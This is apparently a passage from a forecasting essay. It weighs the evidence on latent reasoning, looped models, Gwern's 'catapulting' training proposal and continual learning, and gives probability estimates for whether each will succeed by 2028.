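The token counts include the final answer. Latent reasoning used fewer tokens in every comparison and was much better at planning, which ProsQA tests by asking the model to find a path through a network of invented facts. Written reasoning has to commit to one branch, while a list of numbers can keep several possible branches open. On maths, latent reasoning scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning. Without the gradual replacement of written steps, its maths score dropped to 14.4%, below the 16.5% of a model that gave only the answer.

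That last result suggests that latent reasoning lacks the training data it needs. Models learn to write out their reasoning partly because people have published millions of worked solutions. No similar collection of useful latent steps exists, so Coconut had to start from written ones.

### The cost of giving up parallel training

In ordinary training, a model can predict every token of a 1,000-token text in one pass because all the earlier tokens are known. If each prediction also depends on the latent result of the one before, the model has to work through the text in order, which is slow on today's chips even though the amount of arithmetic may be similar. Coconut's six latent steps on maths problems required seven passes, and a chain of 10,000 steps would require 10,001.

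The *AI 2027* scenario made this cost central to its forecast. Its fictional leading company adopts latent reasoning, which the scenario calls neuralese, in March 2027. The scenario reports no known use of it by leading companies in 2025 and guesses that the gains didn't yet justify the loss of efficiency. It expects that to change as methods improve and as more training comes after the first stage of text prediction. Latent steps would slow reinforcement learning much less than text prediction, because in reinforcement learning a model already writes its attempts one token at a time.

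Latent reasoning is also harder to train with reinforcement learning. Methods such as GRPO need the probability of each solution, which a written solution has because the model chose each word from several. A latent step normally involves no choice, so it has no such probability, and repeated attempts would all be the same. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding random noise to blends of words. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method matched written reasoning when the model had one attempt and beat it when the model had 32. But the best results came from training with the blends and then having the model reason in ordinary words, which is some evidence against the view that written reasoning will disappear.

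Other researchers have kept parallel training by repeating some layers several times before each word. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters, and its reasoning improved when it repeated the layers more times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported that a 2.6-billion-parameter model matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. But it ran its layers four times, which takes about as much arithmetic as a 10-billion-parameter model needs, so the gain was mostly in memory. The approach also resembles the Universal Transformer of 2018, which did badly in the re-test by Narang's team.

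Reasoning in words may also keep small errors from building up, an advantage the capacity calculation leaves out. When a model picks a word, it discards small errors in its internal numbers, much as rounding does. In a long latent chain, they could accumulate. Nobody has shown how much this matters at the scale of a leading model.

Latent reasoning has been public for two years counting from Coconut, or eight counting from Universal Transformers. It had small-scale results from the start, but it has had no public large-scale success and hasn't been widely adopted. A company could have succeeded with it in secret, since one that shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning could change how the model produces that reasoning without their noticing. But the public evidence fits a simpler explanation, which is that the method works but its benefits don't yet justify adopting it.

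A fair test would use a model with at least 100 billion parameters. Developers would train one copy to reason in latent steps and another to reason in words, with the same computing for training and the same time per answer. Latent reasoning would succeed if it scored at least five points higher across hard maths and programming tests, in a result published by the end of 2028. Based on the re-test figures, one published method has about a 5% chance of success. If three versions each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14%. But the versions share the same training problem, so about 10% is a reasonable estimate, with a range from 3% to 25%. The chance of success by March 2027, the date in *AI 2027*, is probably below 3%.

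### Gwern's untested proposal

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a much larger change. Gwern argues that today's models memorise too much, which stops them from finding simpler rules that would work on unfamiliar problems. He would train an enormous network, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on a small but very varied collection of text. The learning rate would repeatedly jump to a high value and fall again. Each jump is meant to catapult the network out of a memorised solution, until it finds a more general one.

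Gwern expects the method to look bad for a long time before it looks good. Suppose an ordinary model's error on hard problems is C^(−0.1), where C is the amount of computing, and a catapulted model's is 3 × C^(−0.2). The catapulted model starts with three times the error but improves faster. The two errors become equal when C^0.1 = 3, at a C of about 59,000. Most people would have stopped the experiment by then, so the researchers would need to fix its length in advance.

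The proposal does include a test that could run on a single graphics processor. Image classifiers make absurd mistakes when a picture is changed in ways too small for people to notice. Gwern predicts that a small classifier trained for a long time with the unusual learning rates might resist such changes without being specially trained to do so. Other theories don't predict this.

Gwern gives no probability or deadline. The re-tests suggest a starting probability of 4% that an untested idea will work, which is high for one this ambitious. Suppose the experiment would succeed 60% of the time if the idea is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong. A success would raise the probability from 4% to 71%, and a failure would lower it to 1.7%. The 60% and 1% are guesses, but few experiments this cheap could change a forecast so much.

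### What would change each judgement

The most informative experiment for continual learning would be to update one model several hundred times on a single customer's work. If the model kept improving at that job without getting worse at anything else, the main prerequisite would be met, and the chance of success by the end of 2028 should rise above 60%. The main remaining obstacle would be serving costs, which usually fall.

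Notes could also make the technique unnecessary. If agents in Epoch AI's board game began to gain as much from their second ten games as from their first ten, companies would have little reason to pay for personal weights. Systems would then be more likely to learn on the job, but less likely to do it by changing their weights.

Latent reasoning lacks evidence that it is useful more than it lacks a technical component. If it beat written reasoning by five points at 8 billion parameters, with equal compute and careful tuning of both methods, its chance would roughly double. Winning by about the same margin at 70 billion would matter more, because it would show that the advantage doesn't shrink as models grow. If the best recipe at that size still ends with the model writing its reasoning in words, the 10% estimate is too high.
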